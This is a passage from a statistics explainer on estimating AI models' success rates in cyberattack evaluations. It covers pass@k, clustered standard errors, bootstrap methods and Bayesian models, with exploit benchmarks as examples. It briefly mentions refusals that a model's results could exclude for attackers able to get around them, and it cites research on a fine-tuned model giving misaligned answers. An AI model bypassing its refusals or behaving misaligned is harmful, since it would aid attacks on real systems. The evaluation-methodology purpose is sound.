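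An evaluator who puts the pooled 30% into the formula instead gets 1 − 0.70^10, or 97%. This wrongly assumes that every new attempt has a 30% chance of success, whatever happened before. A run of failures suggests that the target is one of the hard ones, where further attempts will probably fail too. Extra attempts also add little on targets 1 and 2, where the first attempt nearly always succeeds.

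The 97% is the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in ten attempts if each attempt targets a new flaw, drawn at random from a population like these eight. The 54% is that chance if all ten attempts target the same randomly chosen flaw.

Pooling makes a model look much less consistent than it is. The chance that all k attempts on a target succeed is called pass^k. For k = 10, it averages about 20% over the eight targets, and nearly all of that comes from targets 1 and 2. The pooled calculation gives 0.30^10, or about one in 170,000. Milletarì and Kundu therefore recommend computing both measures for each task and then averaging.

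The 54% is itself slightly too low, because the formula treats each observed rate as the true one. Chen and colleagues showed that this biases the result and gave an unbiased estimator for a target with c successes in n trials:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials from n. The estimator is the share of groups of k recorded trials that contain at least one success. Target 5 had one success in 25 trials, and 40% of the possible groups of ten include that trial, so the estimator gives 40% where the simpler formula gives 34%. Averaged over all eight targets, the estimator gives 57%. For k = 25 it gives 75%, the share of targets solved at least once. The estimator can't be used for k above 25, because each target has only 25 recorded trials.

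Average pass@k over targets also rises slowly at high k. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) reports that the chance of failing all k attempts at any single mathematics problem falls exponentially as k grows. Averaged over problems, that chance falls much more slowly, because some problems are very rarely solved in a single attempt.

A change to a model can raise one success rate and leave another almost unchanged. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) compared two versions of a Qwen model, one of which had received extra training, on 507 business tasks with 20 trials each. The extra training raised the mean success rate by 4 to 15 percentage points, depending on the type of business, but the two versions had almost the same pass@20. If the tasks had been cyberattacks, the training would have made the model more dangerous when an attacker had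 one attempt at each target, but hardly more dangerous when the attacker had 20.

Using pass@k also means assuming that someone can recognize a success. When Chen's team used unit tests to pick the best of 100 attempts, a version of Codex solved 77.5% of problems. When they picked the attempt with the highest model confidence, it solved 44.5%. Hackers usually find out quickly whether they have broken in, but a novice with ten different answers to a laboratory problem might need weeks to find the right one. In that case, pass@10 would probably overstate how much the model helps.

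### Does the attacker pick the easiest target?

Many people in computer security would object that even 54% understates the danger. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) explains that attackers can often fail repeatedly with little consequence, since many of their goals require only one successful campaign. They can also often choose their victims, such as whichever hospital or school has the worst defences. Such an attacker would look for flaws like target 1 and ignore the rest, so the failures on targets 7 and 8 would not make anyone safer.

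Attackers appear to prefer easy targets. Allodi, Massacci and Williams predicted in *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model* that mass attackers would mostly use vulnerabilities that are simple to exploit, and data on real attacks supported this. Easy targets are likely to become more common as AI improves. According to RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, it is reasonable to assume that unskilled people can use AI agents to exploit many unpatched systems, or will be able to very soon.

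The argument fails when the attacker needs one particular system. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* gives the example of soldiers who must enter a specific building and need its door locks disengaged. A weak lock in another city doesn't help them. Failed attempts may also alert the defenders or reveal the attacker's methods, and an intruder who wants to stay inside a network may have to break in again after each eviction. These attackers need reliability more than an occasional success.

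Even attackers who would accept any victim have to find the easy ones. *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* argues that criminals who want money are limited by their average profit, which includes the cost of failed attacks. If one system in 10,000 is worth attacking and a criminal needs one attack in 20 to pay off, the criminal must find a visible feature that is about 500 times more common among the worthwhile systems than among the others. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) uses similar reasoning to explain why most internet users seem to escape harm each year despite their poor security.

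This is a strong objection to looking only at the easiest target, but it depends on attacks being expensive. AI agents that can cheaply examine thousands of systems would weaken it, though it is unclear by how much, because attackers can already scan the internet for vulnerable systems with simple tools.

The attacker's-choice argument also fails if the evaluator picked some targets because they were easy. If targets 1 and 2 were warm-up exercises, included to check that the test environment worked, the model's near-perfect record on them would not show how common such flaws are. Adding targets also can raise the highest success rate on any target but cannot lower it, so a larger evaluation could make the same model look more dangerous.

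If attackers can choose which system to attack, the quantity to estimate is the share of real systems that are as easy as targets 1 and 2. If that share were 25%, as in the example, an attacker who examined 20 random systems would almost certainly find one. If it were 1%, the chance of finding one would be 18%, and the attacker would have to examine about 300 systems to have a 95% chance. We can't tell which share is closer to the truth from results on eight hand-picked targets.

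| What the attacker needs | Suitable estimand | Eight-target example |
|---|---|---|
| A system that the evaluator tested | Success rate on that target | 0% to 100%, depending on the target |
| One particular untested system, with one attempt | Mean over similar targets | 30% |
| One particular untested system, with ten attempts | Pass@10 for each target, then averaged | 54% |
| Repeated success, or success without alerting defenders | Share of targets solved reliably | 2 of 8 |
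| Any vulnerable system | Share of real systems that are easy, and the cost of finding them | Unknown |

If there are only a few elaborate targets, the evaluator can report the success rate for each one. AISI did this for a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed the simulated corporate network in 6 of 10 attempts and a second network, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. Pooling the attempts would have given 9 of 20, which isn't the success rate on either network.

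### Should trials or targets carry equal weight?

The pooled rate weights each target by its number of trials, which is why 100 extra successes on target 1 raised it from 30% to 53%. If the evaluator had instead run 100 more trials on target 8 and all had failed, the pooled rate would have fallen to 20%. The model and targets would be the same in all three cases, which would differ only in how many trials the evaluator ran on each target.

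Weighting targets equally is therefore the safer default. The drawback is that a target with two trials counts as much as one with 100, although its observed rate depends far more on luck. This matters for benchmark accuracy, but much less for generalized accuracy when targets differ as widely as they do here. With the variances from the example, the observed rate of a randomly drawn target has a variance of 0.206 after two trials and 0.181 after 100.

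Neither weighting is right if some types of target are much more common in the real world than in the test. Milletarì and Kundu illustrate this with two tasks, which the model solves 20% and 80% of the time. If the harder task comes up in three cases out of four, the correct rate is 0.75 × 0.20 + 0.25 × 0.80, or 35%, while equal weights would give 50%. In the eight-target example, the 30% success rate would fall to about 12% if flaws like targets 1 and 2 made up only 5% of real flaws.

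However, reweighting can't fill gaps in the data. As Huang notes, if the desired population includes a type of task the evaluator never tested, the evaluator has to narrow the claim or model the missing results.

The definition of a target can also introduce weights. *AgentCyberRange* calculates its web results over vulnerabilities, so the application Mogu-Blog-v2, with 16 vulnerabilities, counts more than five times as much as Apache OFBiz, with three. Someone who wants to know how many applications are at risk would give the two equal weight.

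Refusals also make trial counts unequal. In the benchmark's tests of attacks inside company networks, Claude Opus 4.7 stopped 12 trials for safety reasons, and the published rates leave those trials out. That is appropriate for estimating what the model could do for an attacker who knows how to get around its refusals, but the 12 trials should count as failures for an attacker who doesn't.

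## How is uncertainty calculated when trials share a target?

In the eight-target example, the 30% success rate has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points as an estimate for those eight flaws, but more than 30 points as an estimate for flaws of that kind in general. Both margins are calculated from the same eight counts. Statisticians calculate the larger one with a cluster-robust standard error, which allows trials on the same target to depend on each other in any way but assumes that different targets are independent.

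### Adding before squaring

The calculation starts from residuals, the differences between each trial's outcome and the overall success rate. In the example, a success has a residual of 0.70 (1 minus 0.30) and a failure has a residual of −0.30. The usual calculation squares all 200 residuals and adds the squares to get 42. It then divides the square root of 42 by 200 to get 0.032, or 3.2 percentage points.

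The cluster-robust calculation adds up the residuals on each target before squaring. Each target's sum equals its successes minus 7.5, the number expected in 25 trials at a 30% success rate. If trials are independent, the positive and negative residuals on a target mostly cancel. On target 1, all 25 trials succeeded, so no residuals cancel and the sum is 17.5.

| Target | Successes | Successes minus 7.5 | Squared |
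|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 17.5 | 306.25 |
| 2 | 24 | 16.5 | 272.25 |
| 3 | 6 | −1.5 | 2.25 |
| 4 | 3 | −4.5 | 20.25 |
| 5 | 1 | −6.5 | 42.25 |
| 6 | 1 | −6.5 | 42.25 |
| 7 | 0 | −7.5 | 56.25 |
| 8 | 0 | −7.5 | 56.25 |
| All | 60 | 0 | 798 |

Write D for a target's figure in the third column, G for the number of targets and N for the total number of trials. The cluster-robust standard error is then:

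SE = √(G/(G − 1) × sum of D²) / N

In the example, this is √(8/7 × 798)/200 = 0.151, or 15.1 percentage points, more than four and a half times the usual figure. The formula tends to give too low a result when there are few clusters, and the factor G/(G − 1) partly corrects this.

There is a shortcut when every target has the same number of trials, m. Each D is then m times the gap between the target's success rate and the overall rate, and N is m times G, so m cancels:

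SE = s/√G

Here s is the standard deviation of the targets' success rates. In the example, s is 0.427, and 0.427/√8 is again 0.151. An evaluator can calculate this in a spreadsheet by finding each target's success rate and treating the eight rates as the data.

When targets have unequal numbers of trials, the merged rate's standard error needs the full formula. If the evaluator again runs 100 more trials on target 1 and all succeed, the merged rate rises to 53%. The usual standard error falls from 3.2 to 2.9 points, as if the estimate had become more precise. The cluster-robust standard error rises from 15.1 to 23.5 points, because 125 of the 300 trials are now on a single target.

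The economist Halbert White derived the formula in 1984 for clusters of equal size. Two years later the biostatisticians Kung-Yee Liang and Scott Zeger extended it to unequal clusters and to many more kinds of statistical model. It became popular in economics partly because Stata, a widely used statistics program, included it from 1993. A standard guide for economists is Cameron and Miller (2015), *A Practitioner’s Guide to Cluster-Robust Inference*. (This is Douglas Miller, not the Evan Miller who wrote the guide to error bars for language models.)

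The older approach was to specify how the trials in a cluster are related, for instance by assuming that every pair has the same correlation, and the results were valid only if that assumption was right. The cluster-robust formula doesn't need an assumption about how those trials are related. It still applies if every trial on target 1 gives the same result while results on target 3 vary widely, or if the model keeps notes and improves from one attempt to the next.

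But the formula needs many clusters. Cameron and Miller explain that its estimate of dependence within any single cluster is very poor, and that it becomes accurate only by averaging over clusters. They say "few" can mean fewer than 20 clusters or fewer than 50, depending on the data. Eight is well below both figures, so the 15.1 points are a rough estimate.

### Three intervals for one success rate

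For these eight flaws alone, the uncertainty comes only from chance variation between trials on the same target. The variance within targets, W, is 0.0525 per trial, so the standard error is √(0.0525/200) = 0.016, or 1.6 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from 27% to 33%.

For a claim about flaws of this kind, the standard error is 15.1 points. The evaluator estimated it from only eight rates, so the usual multiplier of 1.96 is too small. The t distribution gives a larger multiplier, which depends on the degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of targets. With 7 degrees of freedom, the multiplier is 2.36, and the interval is 30% plus or minus 35.7 points, or −6% to 66%.

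A success rate can't be negative, so evaluators often calculate its uncertainty interval on the logit scale. The logit of a rate p is ln(p/(1 − p)), which can be any real number.

- The logit of 30% is −0.85.
- The standard error on the logit scale is approximately 0.151/(0.30 × 0.70), or 0.72.
- Multiplying by 2.36 gives a margin of 1.70, so the interval runs from −2.55 to 0.85.
- Converting both ends back into rates gives 7% to 70%.

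The usual interval of 24% to 36% is too wide for the eight flaws alone, because it includes differences between targets as random variation even though the evaluator tested every target equally often. It is far too narrow for drawing conclusions about other flaws. It would be suitable if the evaluator had drawn 200 different flaws at random and attacked each one once.

| What the interval describes | Standard error | 95% interval |
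|---|---|---|
| These eight flaws only | 1.6 points | 27% to 33% |
| Neither (usual calculation) | 3.2 points | 24% to 36% |
| Flaws of this kind, t interval | 15.1 points | −6% to 66% |
| Flaws of this kind, logit scale | 0.72 on the logit scale | 7% to 70% |

An interval of 7% to 70% is wide, but it still makes it unlikely that the model's average success rate on such flaws is 1% or 90%. We can't learn much more from eight targets that differ this much. Even intervals this wide may miss the true rate more than 5% of the time, because the method is unreliable with so few clusters.

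### Clustered errors for language models

The advice to use these standard errors for language models comes largely from Miller, who measured how much difference they make on three tests. DROP and RACE-H have several questions about each passage, and MGSM has the same math problems in several languages. The standard errors below are for Anthropic models.

| Test | Questions | Clusters | Usual SE | Clustered SE | Ratio |
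|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |

A ratio of 1.88 means that MGSM's 2,500 questions give about as much precision as 700 independent ones. Clustering hardly matters for RACE-H, which has only three or four questions per passage. Miller concluded that Meta's published intervals for its Llama 3 models on reading tests were probably too narrow, and recommended reporting the number of clusters next to the number of questions.

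These clusters are groups of different questions. For repeated answers to the same question, Miller recommends averaging the answers to each question, then calculating the standard error from those averages, which is the shortcut above. Inspect, AISI's software package for testing models, already does this, according to Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a plain-language summary of Miller's paper. Miller's formula for clusters leaves out the factor G/(G − 1). This makes no practical difference with 588 passages, but with eight targets the formula gives 14.1 points instead of 15.1.

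Some researchers were using the method by 2026. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) studied a language model that had been trained on a narrow set of bad advice and then behaved badly on unrelated questions. Misaligned answers made up 27.7% of 2,100 judged responses. Nadaf used the 83 prompts as the units, rather than the individual responses, and reported an interval of 21.3% to 34.6%. The usual formula would have given about 26% to 30%.

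Trials can also be clustered in two ways at once, such as by problem and by model. In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) gave 38 models 60 economics problems, with and without an irrelevant passage, and scored 45,402 responses. Responses to the same problem are related, as are responses from the same model, so Akimitsu clustered the standard errors by both problem and model. The irrelevant passage lowered accuracy by 12.3 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.7. If all the responses had been independent, the standard error would have been about half a point. For estimates about a single model, Akimitsu clustered by problem only. Likewise, an evaluation of one model on several targets should cluster by target.

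### Resampling whole targets

The cluster bootstrap replaces the formula with a simulation. Cameron and Miller describe the procedure, which for the eight-target example works as follows.

1. Draw eight targets at random from the original eight, putting each one back before the next draw. Keep all 25 trials of every target drawn.
2. Calculate the success rate over these 200 trials.
3. Repeat this several hundred times. The standard deviation of the resulting rates is the standard error.

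Some targets appear two or three times in a resample and others not at all. In about one resample in ten, targets 1 and 2 are both missing, so the success rate can't exceed 24%. The standard error is about 14.1 percentage points, and the same correction for few clusters raises it to 15.1.

A common mistake is to draw 200 single trials instead of eight whole targets. Every resample then contains roughly 25 trials from each target, so the differences between targets barely affect the result, and the standard error is 3.2 points, the same as in the usual calculation. A third option is to keep all eight targets and resample only the trials within each. This gives a standard error of 1.6 points, which is correct for conclusions about those eight targets alone.

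The free Python library *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) can make the correct calculation easy, because one function resamples whole clusters, including repeated answers to the same question. It also offers standard intervals for a success rate, which assume independent trials. An evaluator who applies one of these to all 200 outcomes will get an interval that is much too narrow.

The formula is quicker for a plain success rate, and Miller prefers it where it is available, as do Cameron and Miller. The bootstrap is more useful for quantities without a simple formula, such as the ratio of two models' success rates.

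An interval computed by resampling describes variation in whatever the evaluator resamples. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports results from SCONE-bench, in which models try to steal simulated funds from 12 smart contracts, programs that control cryptocurrency. Its 90% band comes from resampling pairs, each consisting of a model and its total takings. The band therefore reflects differences between models, but not how the totals might change with 12 other contracts.

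### Which grouping should count?

Trials on different targets may still share a program or a type of flaw, so an evaluator could cluster by target, program or type of flaw. Economists, who have a similar problem, often cluster workers by state but hardly ever by gender or age, although workers of the same gender or age also tend to have related earnings.

Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2022), in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, argued that this correlation is the wrong thing to look at. What matters is how the researcher sampled the units and assigned the treatments. In a 2017 draft of the same paper, they boiled the decision down to two questions:

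- Did the researcher sample whole clusters, so that the population contains clusters missing from the data?
- Did the researcher assign the treatment to whole clusters?

If the answer to both is no, the researcher shouldn't cluster, even if clustering would change the standard error a lot. For example, someone who estimates average income by drawing people at random from the whole country needn't cluster by state, however much incomes differ between states.

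An evaluation of one model has no treatment, so only the question about sampling applies. In the eight-target example, a claim about flaws in general requires clustering by flaw, because the data leave out most flaws. If the claim is only about these eight, the data include all of them, and the standard error of 1.6 points is correct. The intraclass correlation is 0.77 in both cases, so it can't determine whether to cluster.

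Abadie and colleagues also showed that the data can't reveal whether the sampling was clustered. The answer has to come from outside the sample.

Some cases fall in between. Suppose a company's product has ten known flaws, and the evaluator tests eight of them, picked at random. A fifth of the flaws are untested, so the variance is four fifths of the smaller variance plus one fifth of the larger: 0.8 × 0.016² + 0.2 × 0.151². The standard error is 6.9 points.

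Abadie and colleagues argue that clustering can greatly overstate uncertainty. Economists used to think that it could do little harm, and that larger clusters were the cautious choice as long as enough of them remained. Using US census data on 2.6 million people, the paper estimated the difference in earnings between people with and without some college education. Clustering by state made the standard error more than 20 times larger. But the sample included people from every state, and the paper's corrected method gave a standard error only about three times the simple one.

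Intervals that are too wide can also do harm in safety work. A developer could dismiss a worrying success rate as too uncertain to act on, even though the uncertainty came from clustering at the wrong level.

### OSS-Fuzz: entry points inside projects

Clusters are often nested. OSS-Fuzz is a Google service that searches open-source software for flaws by feeding it huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. Each input enters through an entry point, a small piece of code that passes it to the part under test. In an evaluation of the same name, Anthropic gives a model one of these entry points and asks it to find a flaw in fully patched software and start building an attack from it. A crash that corrupts memory scores 0.2, and taking control of the program's execution scores 1.0.

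The version that Anthropic used on Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 had about 830 entry points in 228 projects. Mythos 5.1 scored above zero in 78.7% of trials and reached the top score on 17 targets.

Entry points in the same project often share code, programmers and safety checks. Two of them may lead to the same flaw, just as trials with different starting points in Anthropic's Firefox test exploited the same bugs. The 17 top scores could come from 17 projects or from five.

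If the claim is about open-source projects in general, the project is the right cluster, because the test leaves out most projects. If Anthropic had drawn the entry points at random from Google's full list and wanted to describe only that list, it wouldn't need to cluster by project.

Clustering by project is enough, because the cluster-robust formula allows any dependence inside a project, including dependence between repeated trials on one entry point. In general, when groups are nested, the evaluator only needs to cluster at the highest level they sampled.

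The choice matters less here than in the eight-target example. With one trial per entry point and independent outcomes, the standard error of the 78.7% would be 1.4 points. It would be 2.7 points if every project had the same number of entry points and all entry points in a project always had the same outcome. A few very large projects could raise it further, but with 228 projects the result would probably still be fairly precise.

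### ExploitBench: 41 flaws in one engine

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) has the opposite structure, with many trials on a single piece of software. It collects 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript and WebAssembly code in Google's Chrome browser. Lee and Brumley chose V8 because it is widely used and unusually well defended. A model receives the flawed version and the patch that fixes it, then tries to build an attack. Automatic checks record which of 16 steps the model completes, from reaching the faulty code to running arbitrary code.

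In May 2026, Cheng and colleagues tested Claude Mythos Preview three times on each flaw in each of two versions of the test. In one version, the testing software encouraged the model to continue if it stopped early. By September, Anthropic was running five trials per flaw in each version. This raised the number of runs from 246 to 410, but there were still 41 flaws. Mythos 5.1 completed the final step in 222 of the 410 runs, or 54%.

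| Clusters | Number | Standard error of the 54% | What it could support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 410 | 2.5 points | A claim based on 410 separately drawn flaws |
| Flaws | 41 | Up to 7.9 points | A claim about V8 flaws like these |
| Engines | 1 | Impossible to calculate | A claim about other software |

The 7.9 points would apply if all ten runs on a flaw always had the same outcome. The true figure depends on the results for each flaw.

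The formula can't be used with only one engine, because the residuals of all 410 runs add up to zero and G/(G − 1) requires dividing by zero. As with AISI's simulated corporate network, a claim about other targets needs a separate argument. One could reasonably argue, for instance, that a model able to attack something as well defended as V8 can probably attack many weaker programs too, but this doesn't give a success rate for them.

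Whether outcomes are also grouped by type of flaw, a level between the single flaw and the engine, seems to depend on the model. Lee and Brumley found that several publicly available models could build basic attack components from a type of WebAssembly flaw, but none could do so from flaws in the compiler that speeds up JavaScript while it runs. Outcomes for those models were clearly related within each type, whereas Mythos Preview succeeded on both types.

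This isn't a reason to cluster by type under the rule of Abadie and colleagues. If the claim concerns V8 flaws with the same mix of types, every type is already in the data, as a sample of workers includes both men and women. Separate success rates for each type would be more informative than clustering. Clustering by type would make sense only if the evaluator had drawn a few types from a longer list and wanted to generalize to the rest.

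ExploitGym, a larger benchmark, combines both structures. Anthropic says that 502 of its 869 flaws come from ordinary applications and open-source projects, 181 from V8 and 186 from the Linux kernel. Clustering by piece of software would put 42% of the flaws into two clusters, and the overall success rate would depend heavily on those two. It is better to report the three groups separately. The intervals for V8 and Linux would then each apply only to flaws in that software.

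All the trials in an evaluation usually also share one set of instructions and tools, out of many that could have been used. In Lee and Brumley's tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 used the standard tools on one WebAssembly flaw and got only as far as redirecting the program. With OpenAI's own command-line software, it ran arbitrary code through the same flaw. An interval clustered by flaw doesn't include the variation between sets of tools, so the evaluator has to repeat the test with other tools to measure it.

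## What can be done with only a handful of targets?

In the eight-target example, a 95% cluster-robust interval calculated as if there were many targets runs from 2% to 58%. Allowing for the small number of targets widens it to −6% to 66%. The narrower interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate, using a standard error of 14.1 points calculated without the factor G/(G − 1). It contains the true rate less than 95% of the time.

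One reason is that the calculation measures each target's distance from the observed average, which is based on the same eight targets. They therefore lie closer to it than to the true average for flaws of that kind. With equal numbers of trials per target, this makes the estimated variance an eighth too low. Multiplying it by G/(G − 1), where G is the number of targets, corrects this.

The multiplier of 1.96 also makes no allowance for samples in which the standard error is much too small by chance.

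If the targets' success rates were normally distributed, we could calculate exactly how often the uncorrected interval would miss the true rate. The last column gives the t-distribution multiplier that would bring the miss rate back to 5%.

| Targets | How often the uncorrected 95% interval misses | Correct multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 2.78 |
| 8 | 11% | 2.36 |
| 10 | 10% | 2.26 |
| 20 | 7% | 2.09 |
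| 50 | 6% | 2.01 |

Economists have found similar error rates in simulations, where they know the true answer and can count the mistakes. Cameron, Gelbach and Miller (2008), in *Bootstrap-Based Improvements for Inference with Clustered Errors*, found that with five to thirty clusters, standard tests can produce false positives around 10% of the time when the rate should be 5%. More complicated analyses can do worse. *Improved Inference for CSDID Using the Cluster Jackknife* (2026) examined a popular method for measuring the effects of policies that places adopt at different times. With few clusters, the method's usual standard errors often led to far too many false positives.

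Success rates in cyber evaluations don't follow a normal distribution. Suppose a model always succeeds against one flaw in ten and never against the others, so the true rate is 10%. An evaluator who picks eight flaws at random will draw none of the easy ones 43% of the time (0.9^8). The observed rate and its standard error are then both zero, so the confidence interval has zero width whatever multiplier is used.

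### Correcting the standard error

The simplest remedy is to use the t multiplier together with the factor G/(G − 1), as in the interval of −6% to 66%. This works well if the targets' rates are roughly normal and every target has the same number of trials.

In 2002, the statisticians Robert Bell and Daniel McCaffrey proposed a correction, now usually called CR2, that also handles unequal numbers of trials. A target with many trials pulls the merged rate towards its own rate, which makes its distance from the merged rate misleadingly small. For a plain success rate, CR2 compensates by dividing each target's squared term in the cluster-robust formula by 1 minus that target's share of the trials. When every target has an eighth of the trials, this multiplies each term by 8/7, so the standard error is again 15.1 points.

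The correction matters more if the evaluator runs another 100 trials on target 1 and all succeed. Target 1 then has 42% of the trials, and CR2 raises the standard error of the merged rate from 23.5 to 27.6 points. Bell and McCaffrey also recalculate the degrees of freedom, which fall from 7 to about 4, so the multiplier rises to 2.8. The interval becomes 53% plus or minus 77 points, which covers every possible rate. Averaging the eight targets' rates with equal weight gives the same interval as before, −6% to 66%.

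CR2 removes the bias exactly only if the trials are independent. Clustering violates that assumption, so CR2 is an approximation when the counts are unequal. The degrees of freedom also rely on normality, so CR2 can't correct the results if an evaluator's eight flaws happen to include no easy ones.

An alternative, the cluster jackknife, recalculates the result with each cluster left out in turn and derives a standard error from how much the results vary. *Fast and Reliable Jackknife and Bootstrap Methods for Cluster-Robust Inference* (2023) tested it on simulated data with 50 clusters, sized in proportion to the number of companies incorporated in each US state. The jackknife remained reliable even though this made Delaware's cluster very large. In the simulations of policy effects, it did much better than the usual methods but still gave too many false positives when the policy had reached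 only a few clusters. For eight targets with 25 trials each, it gives the same 15.1 points as the other corrections.

### The wild cluster bootstrap

Cameron and colleagues instead recommended the wild cluster bootstrap, which replaces the t distribution with one built from the data. To check whether the true average could be 70%, for example, an evaluator would do the following.

1. Subtract 70% from each target's success rate.
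2. Choose some of the targets at random and reverse the sign of their differences, keeping all the trials on a target together.
3. Calculate the average difference and its standard error, and divide one by the other.
4. Repeat this many times, and find the share of results at least as far from zero as the one from the real data.

To test an average of 70%, the evaluator can go through every pattern of signs for the targets' differences from 70%. Eight targets allow only 256 patterns, and 10 of them (3.9%) are at least as extreme as the data. Because this share is below 5%, the 95% interval excludes 70%. Testing every possible average in this way gives an interval of 2% to 67%, which, unlike the t interval, contains no impossible rates.

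With five targets, a 95% interval from this method can't exclude any success rate. There are only 32 patterns, and the original data and their mirror image always count as extreme. The share of extreme patterns therefore can't fall below 2 in 32, or 6.25%, which is above the 5% cutoff.

The method also needs assumptions about the clusters. According to *Randomization Inference* (2024), the only analysis of its behaviour with a small, fixed number of clusters is by Canay, Santos and Shaikh (2021). They showed that it is valid if the clusters are large and the explanatory variables have similar distributions in each. A single success rate has no explanatory variables, so it meets the second condition. Comparing two targets that came with hints against six that didn't would violate it.

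Running many trials per target helps only if averaging them makes each target's deviation from the true average roughly normal, and therefore symmetric. If a few targets are easy and most are nearly impossible, the deviations are far from symmetric, no matter how many trials each target has.

Very unequal clusters can also make the wild cluster bootstrap fail. *Genuinely Robust Inference for Clustered Data* (2023) proves that this can happen even with an unlimited number of clusters, if extreme cluster totals are common enough to make their variance infinite. Infinite variance can't arise with 25 trials on every target, but it might be a concern for clusters such as software projects, a few of which are vastly larger than the rest.

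### The Ibragimov–Müller test

In 2010 Rustam Ibragimov and Ulrich Müller suggested estimating the quantity of interest separately in each cluster, then running an ordinary t test on those estimates. They relied on an earlier theorem that a 5% t test gives false positives at most 5% of the time if the estimates are independent and normally distributed around the true value, even when some are much more precise than others. The clusters therefore needn't resemble one another. *Network Cluster-Robust Inference* (2021) also notes this advantage over the wild cluster bootstrap.

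For a success rate, this is the same as the t interval of −6% to 66%. The test is more useful for quantities such as the effect of a hint, as long as the evaluator can estimate that effect on every target by running trials with and without the hint.

The test suits typical economic data better than AI evaluations. An economist with thousands of workers in each of eight regions can often assume that each region's estimate is approximately normally distributed. The success rates in the eight-target example are far from normally distributed, and more trials wouldn't change that.

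### A model of how targets vary

All these methods use the eight observed rates to infer how targets vary. The alternative is to assume a shape for the distribution of success rates and estimate its parameters. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, recommended this for tests of language models with fewer than a few hundred data points. Such tests usually rely on the central limit theorem (CLT), under which the average of many independent values is approximately normal.

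For clustered questions, they used a beta-binomial model. Each target has its own success rate, drawn from a beta distribution, which covers the range from 0 to 1 and can take many shapes. It can have a single hump in the middle or pile up at both ends. Write θ for the average rate across all targets and d for how tightly the targets' rates cluster around it:

rate on target t ~ Beta(dθ, d(1 − θ))

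The intraclass correlation in this model is 1/(1 + d), so the value of 0.77 in the eight-target example corresponds to a d of about 0.3.

The Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a probability distribution for the unknown quantities before the data are seen, and uses the data to update it to a posterior. A 95% credible interval contains 95% of the posterior probability. Bowyer and colleagues used a uniform prior for θ, so every average from 0% to 100% was equally likely at first. For d they used an exponential prior with a mean of 1.

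To compare methods, they drew 100 values of θ and simulated 200 data sets from each, with 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions. They repeated the experiment with five random seeds and measured the coverage of each kind of interval, which is how often it contained the true θ.

The results for small clustered data sets were poor for nearly everything they tried:

| Method | Coverage with few clustered questions |
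|---|---|
| Usual CLT interval | Too low |
| CLT interval with clustered standard error | Too low |
| Bootstrap | Too low |
| Wilson, Clopper–Pearson and simple Bayesian intervals, which assume independence | Off target |
| Bayesian interval from the beta-binomial model | About right at every size |

This is good evidence against using 1.96 clustered standard errors on small tests. It is weaker evidence for the beta-binomial model, because the simulated data came from that model. Bowyer and colleagues also drew θ from other distributions or fixed it at 50%, 80% or 95%, and coverage stayed close to ideal. But they always drew d from the distribution that served as its prior. That distribution produces an intraclass correlation below 0.2 only about 2% of the time, so the simulations provide little evidence about weakly clustered data. They also never tested targets whose rates don't follow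 a beta distribution.

The clustered intervals in the comparison were not corrected for having few clusters. Bowyer and colleagues wrote that they knew of no readily available frequentist method for such data, although the Ibragimov–Müller test would have been a natural candidate. They tried t intervals for the difference between two models on independent questions. Coverage improved, but they dismissed the intervals as useless because with very little data they were more than 100 points wide.

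Their model gives a credible interval of about 17% to 63% for the eight-target example, which is narrower than any of the corrected intervals. The posterior median is about 38%, which is surprisingly high given that the evaluated model succeeded in only 30% of trials.

| Method | 95% interval | What it assumes about the targets |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected clustered interval | 2% to 58% | There are many of them |
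| t, CR2 or Ibragimov–Müller | −6% to 66% | Their rates are roughly normal |
| Wild cluster bootstrap | 2% to 67% | Their rates are symmetric around the average |
| Beta-binomial model | 17% to 63% | Their rates follow a beta distribution |

The shift to 38% comes mostly from assuming a beta distribution. Under that assumption, with an average of 30% and an intraclass correlation of 0.77, about four of the eight targets should have had no successes. Only two had none, while targets 5 and 6 had one each. A higher average fits those counts better, so the estimate rises. Two lucky trials out of 200 can therefore noticeably change the estimated average, but only because the evaluator assumed a beta distribution.

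The prior for d hardly matters here. Raising its mean from 1 to 10, which makes weak clustering far more plausible, moves the interval by only about a percentage point, to 17%–62%. An evaluator who varied only this prior might conclude that the result was robust and overlook the effect of the beta distribution.

### Mixed models and HiBayES

Mixed models allow for more structure, and generalized linear mixed models usually work on the logit scale. In a simple version, the logit of the chance that an AI model answers a question correctly is the model's ability minus the question's difficulty. The analysis treats the difficulties as random draws from a normal distribution and estimates their spread.

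Keller and colleagues fitted such models to the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks. On GPQA-Diamond, the intervals for generalized accuracy were narrower than those from averaging question scores, while the estimates were similar. The fitted model also gave an estimated difficulty for each question. Chemistry questions were harder for the language models than physics or biology questions, but the question writers' own difficulty labels were only weakly related to the estimated difficulties. An evaluator predicting how a model would do on untested flaws should therefore be wary of expert difficulty labels.

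Testing several models on the same targets helps show which of those targets are hard, but not what other targets are like. If 22 models attacked the eight flaws in the example, the estimate of how much difficulty varies would still rest on only eight flaws.

AISI has developed its own tools for this kind of analysis. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes a Bayesian framework with several levels, such as questions within subjects within broad domains. The framework estimates all the levels at once through partial pooling, which moves each group's estimate towards the overall average. Estimates move most for groups with little data, or when the groups look similar.

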